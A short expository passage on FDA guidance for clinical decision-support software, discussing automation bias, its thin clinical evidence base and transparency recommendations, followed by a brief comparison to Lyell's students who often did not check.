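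The FDA cites automation bias as a reason for this criterion. It adds that the bias increases in urgent situations because people have too little time to consider other information. It cites a 2004 aerospace paper for this claim, which experiments with clinicians have barely tested. In its guidance, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, how well it performed in clinical studies and what patient information is missing.

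Both texts ask for conditions that make checking possible, but Lyell's students had such conditions and often did not check.
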